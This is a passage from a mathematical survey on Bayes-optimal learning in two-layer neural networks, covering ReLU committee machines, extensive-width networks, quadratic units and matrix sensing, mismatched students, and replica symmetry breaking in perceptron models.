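Rectified linear units (ReLUs) behave differently. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, study a network whose output is the sum of its ReLU units divided by $\sqrt K$, for large $K$. They use the replica method with a replica-symmetric ansatz and, like Schwarze, draw the student at random at a given temperature, here $1/\beta$. The critical number of examples per weight is

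$$\tilde\alpha_c=\frac{2\pi}\beta+\frac{\pi-2}2 ,$$

which tends to about 0.57 at zero temperature. The plateau before the transition is at $\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}\approx0.09$, and the error leaves it without a jump. They contrast this with sigmoidal units, for which specialisation is first-order.

The argument from the sign committee explains the difference. Suppose the student already knows the sum of the weight vectors. The part of the noiseless output that it still cannot predict has variance $v_0=\frac14-\frac1{2\pi}$. A small overlap $q_d$ reduces this variance by $\frac12c_2^2q_d^2$, where

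$$c_2=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)(z^2-1)\big]$$

for a standard Gaussian $z$ and an activation $\sigma$. The label free entropy is minus half the logarithm of the unexplained variance, plus a constant. With label noise of variance $\Delta$, the gain per hidden unit is therefore $\tilde\alpha c_2^2q_d^2/[4(v_0+\Delta)]$. It exceeds the loss $\frac14q_d^2$ once

$$\tilde\alpha>\frac{v_0+\Delta}{c_2^2}.$$

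For ReLUs $c_2^2=\frac1{2\pi}$, so the threshold is $\frac{\pi-2}2+2\pi\Delta$. This is Afanah and Rosenow's formula with $\Delta=1/\beta$, so temperature shifts the transition exactly as label noise would. For odd activations, including the sign function and sigmoids such as $\tanh$, $c_2$ is zero, so the quadratic gain vanishes and specialisation has to happen by a jump.

At zero temperature the student is Bayes-optimal, so by the Nishimori identity its overlap with the teacher equals the overlap between two students, which grows linearly just above the transition. At positive temperature the student-teacher overlap instead grows as $(\tilde\alpha-\tilde\alpha_c)^{1/2}$, with a coefficient that tends to zero as $\beta\to\infty$.

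Afanah and Rosenow leave open whether the replica-symmetric solution is stable. This matters mainly at positive temperature, where the student is not Bayes-optimal. In the high-temperature limit, their result agrees with a cruder calculation in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025), which uses the annealed approximation and gives a continuous transition at $\beta\tilde\alpha\approx2\pi$ for teachers much narrower than the input.

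### How large the gap can become

The condition $c_2\neq0$ is the first case of a more general criterion. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*, define the noise sensitivity exponent $\beta_\star$ of an activation as the smallest whole number $k\ge1$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(z)^k(z^2-1)\big]\neq0 .$$

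ReLUs have $\beta_\star=1$. The even polynomial $z^4-6z^2+3$ has $\beta_\star=2$, and so do most activations for which $c_2=0$. Larger exponents require fine-tuning.

The exponent is easiest to understand for one hidden unit ($K=1$) with an even activation and labels $y=\sqrt\lambda\,\sigma(h)+\text{noise}$, with small signal strength $\lambda$. The critical ratio for AMP then satisfies $1/\alpha_c=\mathbb{E}_y\big[(\mathbb{E}[h^2-1\mid y])^2\big]$. Expanding the inner expectation in powers of $\sqrt\lambda$ gives terms of order $\lambda^{k/2}$ with coefficients proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^k(h^2-1)]$. The first non-zero term has $k=\beta_\star$, and squaring it gives $\alpha_c$ of order $\lambda^{-\beta_\star}$. An optimal student needs only on the order of $1/\lambda$ examples per dimension. At $\lambda=0.01$ and $\beta_\star=2$, AMP needs about 10,000 examples per dimension and the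 optimal student about 100, up to constants. Defilippis and colleagues prove both rates.

In a wide committee, the other $K-1$ units act on any one unit like Gaussian noise, so each unit has an effective signal strength of $1/K$. For even activations, Defilippis and colleagues prove that AMP specialises at a sample ratio of order $K^{\beta_\star}$. They estimate that the optimal student needs at most slightly more than $K$ examples per dimension, but this estimate relies on a large-$K$ expansion and on symmetry between the units, and they do not present it as a theorem.

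For activations that are not even, both sides are predictions. If $\beta_\star=1$, AMP specialises at a sample ratio $\alpha$ of order $K$, as in the ReLU network. If $\beta_\star>1$, it stays unspecialised at least while $\alpha$ is much smaller than $K^{3/2}$. Defilippis and colleagues expect that the power $\frac32$ comes only from the precision of their error estimates, and they ask whether the true threshold is again of order $K^{\beta_\star}$.

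The sign function is a difficult case for this conjecture. Every power of it is either the function itself or the constant 1, so the expectation is zero for all $k$ and $\beta_\star$ is infinite. Taken literally, the conjecture would mean no power of $K$ is enough for AMP to specialise, but the calculation of Aubin and colleagues, for a committee that outputs only the sign of the total, allows a threshold of order $K^2$.

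## Networks whose hidden layer grows with the input

The theorem for a few hidden units keeps $K$ fixed as $n$ grows, so it describes networks whose hidden layer is much smaller than the input. Here $K$ grows in proportion to $n$, with a fixed ratio $\kappa=K/n$, so the first layer has $nK=\kappa n^2$ weights. What a student can learn depends on whether the number of examples $m$ is of order $n$ or $n^2$. In the second case we write $\bar\alpha=m/n^2$.

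### Why the overlap matrix no longer helps

For fixed $K$, a few overlaps replace thousands of weights. With $n=10^4$ inputs and $K=5{,}000$ hidden units, four copies of the network have 200,000,000 weights, and their overlap matrix has 200,010,000 distinct entries, so using overlaps no longer reduces the number of variables. The saddle-point method also fails, because the number of integration variables is now of order $n^2$, the same order as the exponent. *Statistical physics of deep learning* says that the techniques for narrow networks lead to overlap matrices of a "prohibitive dimension" at this width.

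Most entries of the overlap matrix are small, but we cannot ignore them. The overlap between two unrelated weight vectors is of order $1/\sqrt n$. There are about $K^2$ such entries, and their squares add up to order $n$, as much as the squares of the $K$ entries for matching student and teacher units. The cubes of the small entries add up to at most order $\sqrt n$, which is negligible.

The large-$K$ calculation for the committee machine avoids this difficulty by sending $n$ to infinity first, which makes the small entries vanish.

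We can estimate how many examples each part of the network requires. Expand the activation in Hermite polynomials,

$$\sigma(h)=c_1h+\tfrac{c_2}{2}(h^2-1)+\tfrac{c_3}{6}(h^3-3h)+\cdots,$$

where $c_1=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)z]$ and $c_2=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)(z^2-1)]$ for a standard Gaussian $z$. If the weights are random and unknown, the outputs for two inputs $X_\mu$ and $X_\nu$ have the covariance

$$\sum_{\ell\ge1}\frac{c_\ell^2}{\ell!}\Big(\frac{X_\mu\cdot X_\nu}{n}\Big)^\ell .$$

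For different inputs the bracket is of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the squared correlations of one output with $m$ others that come from the degree-$\ell$ term add up to about $m/n^\ell$. A student who uses only these correlations needs about $n$ examples to learn the linear part, $n^2$ for the quadratic part and $n^3$ for the cubic part. But the network has only about $n^2$ weights, so with about $n^2$ examples a student may be able to find the weights themselves, and would then learn every part at once.

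### With few examples the network acts as a linear model

Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier (2023), in *Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning*, consider a student who must learn both layers. The labels are

$$Y_\mu=f\Big(\frac1{\sqrt K}\sum_{l=1}^K a_l^*\,\sigma(h_{\mu l})\Big)+\sqrt\Delta\,Z_\mu,$$

where all weights in both layers are independent standard Gaussians. They compare this model with a generalised linear model, a network with no hidden layer:

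$$Y_\mu^\circ=f\Big(c_1\frac{X_\mu v^*}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt\nu\,\xi_\mu\Big)+\sqrt\Delta\,Z_\mu,\qquad \nu=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]-c_1^2 .$$

Here $v^*$ is a single Gaussian weight vector and $\xi_\mu$ is Gaussian noise. The linear part of the activation survives, and noise of the same variance replaces the rest. (The theorem as printed has $\epsilon^2$ where this definition has $\nu$, but the later formulas in the paper need $\epsilon=\nu$.)

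The theorem has these hypotheses:

- The activation $\sigma$ is odd and three times continuously differentiable, with bounded derivatives.
- The output function $f$ and its first two derivatives are bounded.
- The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the label noise $\Delta$ is positive.

The free entropies per example then differ by at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\Big(1+\frac mn\Big)\Big(\frac mK+\frac m{n^{3/2}}+\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big)} .$$

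When $m$ is proportional to $n$, this bound vanishes only if $K$ is much larger than $m$. When $m$ grows faster than $n$, it vanishes if $m\ll n^{5/4}$ and $K\gg m^2/n$. If $K$ is proportional to $n$, the bound vanishes only when $m\ll n$. For $n=m=10^4$ and $K=10^6$, it is about $0.24$ times an unspecified constant.

The proof interpolates between the two models along a path fixed in advance, gradually replacing the network's output with the linear part plus noise. Since both ends are models of the same size, the path does not have to follow an overlap. The proof therefore needs no Jacobian condition, and no counterpart of the unproved inequality for the committee machine. Integration by parts turns the derivative of the free entropy into a sum over pairs of examples. This sum is small because the outputs of the two models have nearly the same covariance. The theorem for one hidden unit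 then gives the free entropy of the linear model.

Cui, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2023), in *Optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width*, had already used the replica method to conjecture the same kind of equivalence for networks of any fixed depth when $m$, $n$ and $K$ are all proportional. They assumed that the student does not specialise, meaning that no student weight vector has more than an $O(1/\sqrt n)$ overlap with a teacher vector. Their reason was that specialisation in committee machines requires a sample ratio $\alpha=m/n$ of order $K$, whereas here $\alpha$ stays fixed while $K$ grows. Their formulas also imply that ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, reaches the Bayes-optimal error with the right penalty.

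Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025), in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models*, proved this conjecture for inputs with identity covariance. They remove the hidden layers one at a time, adding some Gaussian noise at each step. Both $\sigma$ and $f$ must be odd and twice continuously differentiable with bounded first and second derivatives, which allows the identity as output function. If $d$ is the smallest layer size, counting the input, the mutual information per example changes by at most a constant times

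$$\Big(1+\sqrt{\frac md}+\frac md\Big)\frac1{\sqrt d}.$$

This bound vanishes whenever $m\ll d^{3/2}$, so the equivalence extends somewhat beyond the proportional case. With $n=m=K=10^4$, the bound is $0.03$ times a constant. The generalisation errors of the two models also become equal. Each error is for a student that learns from data generated by its own model, so the theorem does not give the error of a linear model trained on the network's labels.

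The activation $\sigma(h)=\mathrm{erf}(2h)$, a smooth version of the sign function, shows how much the student misses. For this function,

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)\sigma(z')]=\tfrac2\pi\arcsin\tfrac{8q}9$$

when $z$ and $z'$ are standard Gaussians with correlation $q$. This gives $c_1^2\approx0.566$, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]\approx0.697$ and $\nu\approx0.131$. Let the output function be the identity and the label noise $\Delta=0.1$. The quadratic equation from the linear example, with noise $(\nu+\Delta)/c_1^2\approx0.41$ relative to the signal, gives the optimal error on the noiseless output:

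| Examples per input dimension | Optimal error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.697 |
| 1 | 0.395 |
| 4 | 0.197 |
| 20 | 0.143 |
| large, but with $m\ll n^{3/2}$ | 0.131 |

The error cannot fall below $\nu$ in this regime, because the non-linear part of the network acts as noise for every possible student.

### Quadratic units and matrix sensing

To learn more than the linear part, the student needs a number of examples of order $n^2$. Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved this case for quadratic hidden units, with a prediction from the replica method. The labels are

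$$y=\frac1K\sum_{l=1}^K\big(h_l+\sqrt\Delta\,z_l\big)^2,$$

with Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise $z_l$ inside each unit.

Expanding the square shows that the label depends on the weights only through the $n\times n$ matrix $S^*=\frac1K\sum_lw_l^*w_l^{*\mathsf T}$, where $w_l^*$ is the weight vector of unit $l$. After centring and multiplying by $\sqrt n$, the label becomes

$$\tilde y=\mathrm{Tr}(\Phi S^*)+\sqrt{\tilde\Delta}\,\xi,\qquad \Phi=\frac{xx^{\mathsf T}-I}{\sqrt n},\qquad \tilde\Delta=\frac{2\Delta(2+\Delta)}\kappa .$$

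This is a matrix-sensing problem, where the task is to recover an unknown matrix from noisy linear measurements. It resembles the model with one hidden unit, but the unknown is a matrix with correlated entries. The only overlap is the normalised trace of the product of a posterior sample of $S$ and $S^*$, so the optimisation is again over two numbers, $q$ and $r$.

The label problem keeps its earlier form. The weight problem becomes matrix denoising, where the student sees $\sqrt r\,S^*$ plus a symmetric Gaussian noise matrix. The distribution of $S^*$ does not change under rotations, so the best estimate keeps the eigenvectors of the noisy matrix and corrects only its eigenvalues. The error then depends only on $\mu_{1/r}$, the limiting eigenvalue density of $S^*$ plus noise of variance $1/r$. At the optimum,

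$$1-2\bar\alpha+\frac{\tilde\Delta r}2=\frac{4\pi^2}{3r}\int\mu_{1/r}(y)^3\,dy,$$

and the optimal error, scaled to equal one without data, is $2\bar\alpha\kappa/r-\kappa\tilde\Delta/2$.

We can check the equation in the noiseless case with a very wide hidden layer. When $\kappa$ is large, $S^*$ is close to the identity plus a Gaussian symmetric matrix with entries of variance $1/(\kappa n)$ off the diagonal. Its eigenvalues follow a semicircle, and the right-hand side becomes $1/(1+r/\kappa)$. The error is then $1-2\bar\alpha$. This is the expected result for linear regression, because a symmetric matrix has about $n^2/2$ free entries and each example determines one of them.

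For narrower layers, noiseless learning becomes perfect at

$$\bar\alpha=\kappa-\frac{\kappa^2}2\quad(\kappa\le1),$$

which is the number of free parameters of a symmetric matrix of rank $K$, divided by $n^2$. At $\kappa=\frac12$ the student needs $0.375\,n^2$ examples, or three for every four weights. As $\kappa\to0$ the error depends only on $\tilde\alpha=m/(nK)$. It stays at one until $\tilde\alpha=\frac12$ and then follows $4\tilde\alpha(1-\tilde\alpha)$ down to zero at $\tilde\alpha=1$. Maillard and colleagues obtain the same curve from the fixed-$K$ theory by letting $K$ grow after $n$.

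Any rotation that mixes the hidden units leaves $S^*$ unchanged, and the Gaussian prior gives all these rotated networks equal probability. Even a student that predicts perfectly therefore cannot recover the individual weight vectors, so quadratic networks with Gaussian weights do not specialise.

Maillard and colleagues also built an algorithm, GAMP-RIE, that alternates a step of approximate message passing with the optimal correction of the eigenvalues. Its equations had a single fixed point for all the parameters they tried, so they found no computational gap. In noiseless experiments, gradient descent from a random start had about twice the optimal error, and averaging its predictions over many starts brought the error very close to the optimum. Similarly, a single posterior sample has twice the error of the posterior average.

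Their proof sketch relied on the conjectures that Gaussian matrices can replace the measurement matrices $\Phi$ and that the one-unit formula extends to a matrix unknown. Xu, Maillard and colleagues (2025) proved both in *Fundamental Limits of Matrix Sensing*, for a general class of rotationally invariant unknowns. To justify the replacement, they gradually rotate each $\Phi$ into a Gaussian matrix and show that the free entropy does not change in the limit. They then apply adaptive interpolation along a path with two scalar strengths, as with one hidden unit, instead of two matrices. Since the entries of $S^*$ are not independent, they control the fluctuations of the free entropy with an inequality for the eigenvalues.

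Their theorem for quadratic networks also assumes that every label contains additional Gaussian noise, outside the hidden units, of variance $\Delta_0/n$ with $\Delta_0>0$. (The definition of the model omits the factor $1/n$, but the rescaled labels in the proof require it.) This noise adds $\Delta_0$ to $\tilde\Delta$. The theorem also requires $\kappa\ne1$, because the proof lacks the eigenvalue inequality at $\kappa=1$. Xu and colleagues believe that the noise assumption can be relaxed, but as stated the theorem does not cover the noiseless threshold for perfect learning. David Gamarnik and coworkers had already proved by other means that about $n^2/2$ examples suffice when $\kappa\ge1$.

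### General activations near interpolation

In May 2025 Jean Barbier, Francesco Camilli, Minh-Toan Nguyen, Mauro Pastore and Rudy Skerk published a formula for general activations in *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation*. They extended it to deeper networks in *Statistical physics of deep learning*. "Near interpolation" means the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights, so $m$ is of order $n^2$.

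The labels are drawn from $P_{\rm out}\big(\cdot\mid\frac1{\sqrt K}\sum_la_l^*\sigma(h_l)\big)$, with $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]=0$. In the Hermite expansion, the linear part of the output depends on the vector $\sum_la_l^*w_l^*$, which has $n$ entries, so a student with $n^2$ examples learns it perfectly. The quadratic part depends on the matrix $\sum_la_l^*w_l^*w_l^{*\mathsf T}$, which the student can partly learn without knowing the individual weight vectors. The higher-order parts act as noise until the student begins to identify those vectors.

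Two kinds of order parameter describe the state of the student:

- $R$ is the normalised overlap between the student's and the teacher's quadratic matrices.
- $Q(a)$ is the overlap between student and teacher weight vectors whose second-layer weight is $a$. A non-zero value means that these units have specialised.

Each has a conjugate, $\hat R$ and $\hat Q(a)$. To compute the covariance between the outputs of two posterior samples for the same new input, one needs only

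$$\mathcal C(R,Q)=c_1^2+\tfrac12c_2^2R+\mathbb{E}_a\big[a^2g(Q(a))\big],\qquad g(x)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}\frac{c_\ell^2}{\ell!}x^\ell .$$

The reduction to these quantities uses the count at the start of this section, by which the small overlaps between unrelated units are negligible when raised to the third power or higher. It also assumes that each student unit aligns with at most one teacher unit.

Normalised by $n^2$, the potential is

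$$\bar\alpha\,\Psi(\mathcal C;\mathcal C_{\max})+\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[\psi(\hat Q(a))-\tfrac12Q(a)\hat Q(a)\big]+\tfrac14(1+\kappa\bar a^2-R)\hat R+\iota(\tau)-\iota(\hat R+\tau).$$

Here $\bar a$ is the mean of the second-layer weights, which have second moment one, and $\mathcal C_{\max}=c_1^2+\frac12c_2^2(1+\kappa\bar a^2)+g(1)$ is the variance of the teacher's output. The first two terms have the same form as for a single hidden unit. The function $\iota(x)$ is the information, per $n^2$, that a noisy copy of strength $x$ gives about the quadratic matrix. Partial knowledge of the weight vectors also gives information about this matrix, as if from a noisy copy of strength $\tau$, where $\tau$ solves ${\rm mmse}(\tau)=1-\mathbb{E}_a[a^2Q(a)^2]$ and ${\rm mmse}$ is the error of the denoising problem. The predicted free entropy is the largest value of the potential among its stationary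 points.

The formula needs no overlap for the second layer. That layer has only $K$ weights, which carry negligible information compared with the $n^2$ labels, so the limit is the same whether the student is given these weights or has to learn them.

For odd activations, $c_2=0$ and the formula becomes much simpler. The covariance no longer depends on $R$, so $\hat R=0$ and the two $\iota$ terms cancel. Suppose that all second-layer weights equal one, the first-layer weights are Gaussian and the labels have Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$. The potential per weight, measured from the unspecialised state, is then

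$$\tfrac12\big[Q+\ln(1-Q)\big]-\frac{\tilde\alpha}2\ln\frac{\Delta+g(1)-g(Q)}{\Delta+g(1)},\qquad\tilde\alpha=\frac m{nK}.$$

The potential no longer depends on the ratio $\kappa$, and it has the same form as in the fixed-$K$ theory when $K$ is taken to infinity after $n$. So, according to the formula, the order of the two limits matters only if the activation has a quadratic part.

For $\mathrm{erf}(2h)$ with $\Delta=0.1$, the error stays at $g(1)=\nu\approx0.131$, its value at the end of the linear regime, until there are about $3.2$ examples per weight. Then $Q$ jumps from zero to about $0.86$ and the error falls to about $0.064$. No theorem covers the plateau between $m\approx n^{3/2}$, up to which the equivalence with a linear model is proved, and $m$ of order $n^2$.

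### Numerical checks and what remains unproved

The central assumption is that, for a new input, the outputs of the teacher and of any fixed number of posterior samples are jointly Gaussian. With few examples, this follows from the equivalence with a linear model. Near interpolation, it is a hypothesis. *Statistical physics of deep learning* tests it on networks with $n=300$ inputs, 150 ReLU units and $3n^2$ examples, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample the posterior. On 50,000 new inputs, the histograms of the teacher's and student's outputs agreed with the predicted Gaussian distributions, and the joint moment generating function deviated from the Gaussian prediction by about 1.5% on average.

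They also compared the predicted errors with simulations at $n=150$ and $K=75$. Monte Carlo runs that began at the teacher's weights followed the predicted optimal curve for both ReLU and $\tanh(2h)$ units. This confirms the predicted error of the specialised state but does not show that a student could find that state. When all second-layer weights were equal, ReLU runs that began at random weights stayed in the unspecialised state. When an algorithm did find the specialised state, its training time grew exponentially with $n$. An extension of GAMP-RIE matched the unspecialised solution at every sample size, but it cannot specialise by construction.

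Networks with quadratic units allow a stricter test, because Xu and colleagues' theorem gives the correct answer. For Gaussian weights and $\kappa$ below about one, the general formula appears to have its maximum at a positive overlap $Q$, although the symmetry of the model requires $Q=0$. The predicted free entropy is within about 1% of the true value. Barbier and his coauthors cannot tell whether the formula or their numerical solution is slightly wrong, because the potential is very flat and its matrix integrals are hard to evaluate. Setting $Q=0$ by hand recovers the theorem's result.

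The weakest step in the derivation concerns the quadratic matrix. Counting the matrices with a given overlap $R$ requires their distribution for given $Q$, which is intractable. The physicists replaced it with a simpler distribution that has the right second moment, so in the first paper they offered the formulas as approximations that they did "not expect" to be exact. In the later paper they conjecture that the formula is exact for one hidden layer when $c_2=0$, where this step disappears, and they give a partial proof for a special case. They leave the question open for $c_2\ne0$.

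Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, support the formula for $c_2=0$ with a second derivation, which avoids replicas by removing one hidden unit and treating the rest of the network as noise. Their argument is also heuristic. It assumes that the overlap of each unit concentrates, and that a student unit has only a small overlap with every other teacher unit. They prove the second assumption when all second-layer weights are equal, using the interchangeability of the units. In a limited search, I found no proof of the formula for general activations from 2026, and no correction to it.

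The table compares the regimes. All the results concern the limit of large $n$ with Gaussian inputs.

| Result | Width $K$ | Examples $m$ | Activation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camilli and colleagues, 2023 | much larger than $m$ and $m^2/n$ | $m\ll n^{5/4}$ | odd, smooth | theorem |
| Cui and colleagues | $\propto n$ | $\propto n$ | odd | replica prediction |
| Camilli and colleagues, 2025 | $\propto n$ | $m\ll n^{3/2}$ | odd, smooth | theorem |
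| Maillard and colleagues | $\propto n$ | $\propto n^2$ | quadratic | replica prediction |
| Xu and colleagues | $\propto n$, $\kappa\ne1$ | $\propto n^2$ | quadratic | theorem, with extra label noise |
| *Statistical physics of deep learning* | $\propto n$ | $\propto n^2$ | general | replica prediction, conjectured exact for $c_2=0$ |
| Nguyen and Barbier | $\propto n$, at most $n$ | $m\gg n$ | $c_2=0$ | heuristic, without replicas |

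### Hidden units of unequal importance

Nguyen and Barbier's method also applies when a few hidden units contribute much more to the output than the others. They normalise the second-layer weights so that $\sum_ia_i^2=1$ and order them from largest to smallest. To a student who is trying to learn unit $i$, the label noise and everything still unknown about the network are noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio of the unit is

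$$\frac mn\cdot\frac{a_i^2}{\Delta+\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the optimal error. The student learns the unit once this ratio exceeds a threshold that depends only on the activation. As $m$ grows, the units cross the threshold one after another. Each overlap jumps from zero because $c_2=0$, as in the sign committee.

If the weights decrease as a power law, $a_i\propto i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>\frac12$, the number of learned units grows as $(m/n)^{1/(2\beta)}$. Each learned unit contributes an error of order $n/m$, because the student must estimate its $n$ weights. The unlearned units contribute the sum of their $a_i^2$, which is of the same order as the total error from the learned units. The optimal error therefore falls as $m^{1/(2\beta)-1}$ until the student has learned all $K$ units, and as $1/m$ after that. For $\beta=1$, a hundred times as many examples let the student learn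 ten times as many units and reduce the error tenfold. With this $\beta$, learning the weakest unit takes of order $K^2n$ examples, far more than the number of weights.

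## Students that do not match the teacher

The theorems for narrow networks assume a Bayes-optimal student. Real students may have the wrong number of hidden units or a wrong idea of the noise. Many have no probabilistic model at all and simply minimise a training loss. One family of distributions covers most of these cases. The student gives each weight matrix $w$ a probability proportional to

$$P_S(w)\,\exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{\mu=1}^m \ell\big(Y_\mu,\tfrac1{\sqrt n}X_\mu w\big)\Big),$$

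where $P_S$ is the student's prior, $\ell$ is a loss and $\beta$ is an inverse temperature. If the loss is half the squared error, the noise is Gaussian and $P_S$ is the true prior, $\beta=1/\Delta$ gives the Bayes-optimal posterior. Any other $\beta$ amounts to a wrong noise level, and as $\beta\to\infty$ only the minimisers of the loss remain.

### A wrong noise level in the linear example

The Nishimori identity fails for a mismatched student. The linear example with $\alpha=1$ and true noise variance $\Delta=\frac12$ shows the effect on the overlaps. Suppose the student assumes noise variance $s$ instead. The student's posterior mean is then ridge regression with penalty $s$. With $\eta=\eta(1/s)$ from the Marchenko–Pastur calculation, which satisfies $\eta^2+s\eta=s$, the overlap between a posterior sample and the teacher is $1-\eta$. The overlap between two posterior samples is

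$$1-\eta+(\Delta-s)\,\frac{1-\eta}{2\eta+s}.$$

The two agree only when $s=\Delta$.

| Assumed noise $s$ | Sample and teacher | Two samples | Sample with itself | Error | Free entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.667 | 0.933 | 1.267 | 0.600 | −1.622 |
| 1/2 (true) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 | −1.516 |
| 4/3 | 0.333 | 0.229 | 0.896 | 0.563 | −1.593 |

A student that assumes too little noise fits the noise in the labels, so its samples agree with one another much more than with the teacher. As $s\to0$, the error grows without bound, roughly as $1/(4\sqrt s)$. The free entropy is lower for both mismatched students because it is the average log-probability of the labels under the student's model, which cannot exceed their average log-probability under the true model.

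The overlaps in this example still concentrate because the posterior is Gaussian, so replica symmetry still holds and only the number of unknowns grows. With non-linear units or $\pm1$ weights, the overlaps may not concentrate. The proof by adaptive interpolation cannot settle whether they do, because it relies on the Nishimori identity. Aubin and colleagues say that their proof does not extend easily to a student with a different number of hidden units from the teacher.

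### From a number to a path

Replica symmetry breaking means that the overlap between two independent samples from the student's distribution, for the same data set, stays random as $n$ grows. This happens when the distribution splits into separate clusters, so that the overlap depends on whether the two samples fall in the same one. These clusters are not related by a symmetry such as swapping hidden units, and they change the free entropy.

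The order parameter must now describe a distribution of overlaps. For one hidden unit with weights of length $\sqrt n$, we can use an increasing function $p(u)$ on $[0,1)$, where the overlap is below $p(u)$ with probability $u$. Physicists call such a function a path.

- A constant path, $p(u)=q$, is the replica-symmetric case.
- A path with one jump, from $q_0$ to $q_1$ at $u=s$, describes one-step replica symmetry breaking. Two samples share a cluster with probability $1-s$.
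- A path that increases continuously describes clusters within clusters without end, which physicists call full replica symmetry breaking.

The perceptron without a teacher is the model in which mathematicians have carried this furthest. Its partition function is

$$\mathcal Z_n=\int dP(w)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{\mu=1}^m U\big(\tfrac1{\sqrt n}X_\mu w\big)\Big),$$

where $U$ rewards or penalises the hidden input of each example. The labels are random signs, and multiplying each input by its label removes them. Choosing $U=-\beta$ for negative arguments and $0$ otherwise counts the errors. The formula for the free entropy is

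$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\mathbb{E}\ln\mathcal Z_n=\inf_p\big\{C(p)+\alpha\,\Phi_U(p)\big\}.$$

The label term $\Phi_U$ comes from nested averages. For a path with one jump it is

$$\Phi_U(p)=\mathbb{E}_V\,\frac1s\ln\mathbb{E}_{V'}\Big[\Big(\mathbb{E}_u\,e^{U(\sqrt{q_0}V+\sqrt{q_1-q_0}\,V'+\sqrt{1-q_1}\,u)}\Big)^{s}\Big],$$

with $V$, $V'$ and $u$ independent standard Gaussians. Each further jump adds one more average. If $q_0=q_1=q$, the middle average disappears and leaves $\mathbb{E}_V\ln\mathbb{E}_u e^{U(\sqrt q\,V+\sqrt{1-q}\,u)}$. This is the label problem with $e^U$ as the channel, except that no teacher supplies the labels.

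The term $C(p)$ is the cost of arranging the weights with those overlaps. For weights of fixed length,

$$C(p)=\frac12\int_0^1\Big(\frac1{D_p(v)}-\frac1{1-v}\Big)dv,\qquad D_p(v)=\int_v^1\gamma_p(x)\,dx,$$

where $\gamma_p(x)$ is the probability that the overlap is at most $x$. A constant path gives $\frac12\big[\frac q{1-q}+\ln(1-q)\big]$. For $\pm1$ weights, $C$ is the convex conjugate of the free energy of a single weight in a random field with the same nested structure.

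With a teacher, eliminating $r$ gave $\sup_q[\alpha\Psi(q)-\psi^*(q)]$. Here the term corresponding to $\psi^*(q)$ has the opposite sign, and the supremum becomes an infimum. The number of replica pairs caused the same reversal in models without a teacher.

As a check, suppose that $U$ allows no errors, and take a constant path with value $q$ close to $1$. The term that does not involve the labels is about $\frac1{2(1-q)}$. The label term is $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\ln\mathcal N\big(\sqrt q\,V/\sqrt{1-q}\big)$, which is about $-\frac\alpha{4(1-q)}$, because only negative $V$ contribute. For $\alpha>2$ the sum falls to minus infinity as $q\to1$, so no weight vector fits all the examples. The threshold $\alpha=2$ is Gardner's storage capacity of two examples per weight.

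### When the path is constant

When the weights have fixed length and no errors are allowed, the solutions are the part of a sphere inside an intersection of half-spaces, and convexity keeps the path constant. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) attributes the rigorous results on the model to this convexity. The problem is no longer convex if the weights are $\pm1$ or if the margin, the minimum value required of each example's hidden input, is negative.

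More generally, replica symmetry holds if the logarithm of the student's distribution is a concave function of the weights. Chen and Mourrat (2026), in *On Hamilton-Jacobi equations and perceptron models*, recall this for real-valued weights with a log-concave prior and a concave reward $U$, where a few numbers determine the free entropy. Two-layer networks rarely meet this condition. If the hidden units are interchangeable, a log-concave posterior cannot specialise, because its overlaps concentrate on a value that does not change when two student units are swapped.

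Replica symmetry also holds when there are few examples. Talagrand proved the symmetric formula for $\pm1$ weights at small $\alpha$, and *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities* (Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues, 2022) gave a new proof for a wider class of rewards.

Physicists predict that the typical solutions of the $\pm1$ perceptron are isolated points, a state they call frozen. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026) use the replica method in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* and find that the frozen state persists at every positive temperature if the loss counts errors, with and without a teacher.

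A rough count shows why freezing occurs at positive temperature when the penalty per violation is constant. Flipping a small fraction $\delta$ of the weights changes each hidden input by an amount of order $\sqrt\delta$, so a fraction of order $\sqrt\delta$ of the examples cross the decision boundary. This lowers the exponent of the Gibbs weight by order $n\sqrt\delta$. The logarithm of the number of ways to choose the flipped weights is only about $n\delta\ln(1/\delta)$, which is much smaller. If the penalty for a violation of size $x$ is instead $\beta x^\gamma$, Malatesta and colleagues expect freezing at positive temperature only for $\gamma<\frac12$.

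As long as there are exponentially many isolated clusters, two samples almost never fall in the same one, so their overlap concentrates on $q_0$ and the symmetric formula still gives the correct free entropy. For the zero-margin perceptron, the formula remains correct until the logarithm of the number of solutions reaches zero, at about 0.833 examples per weight. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard predicted this capacity in 1989. Jian Ding and Nike Sun proved that it is a lower bound, and Brice Huang proved that it is an upper bound, each assuming a numerical condition. Yitzchak Shmalo completed the proof in 2026 by verifying both conditions by computer.

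The equilibrium formula does not predict which solutions an algorithm finds. Malatesta and colleagues used message passing to reach rare, dense regions of weights with a few training errors, and networks with these weights still generalised well.

### The perceptron theorems of 2026

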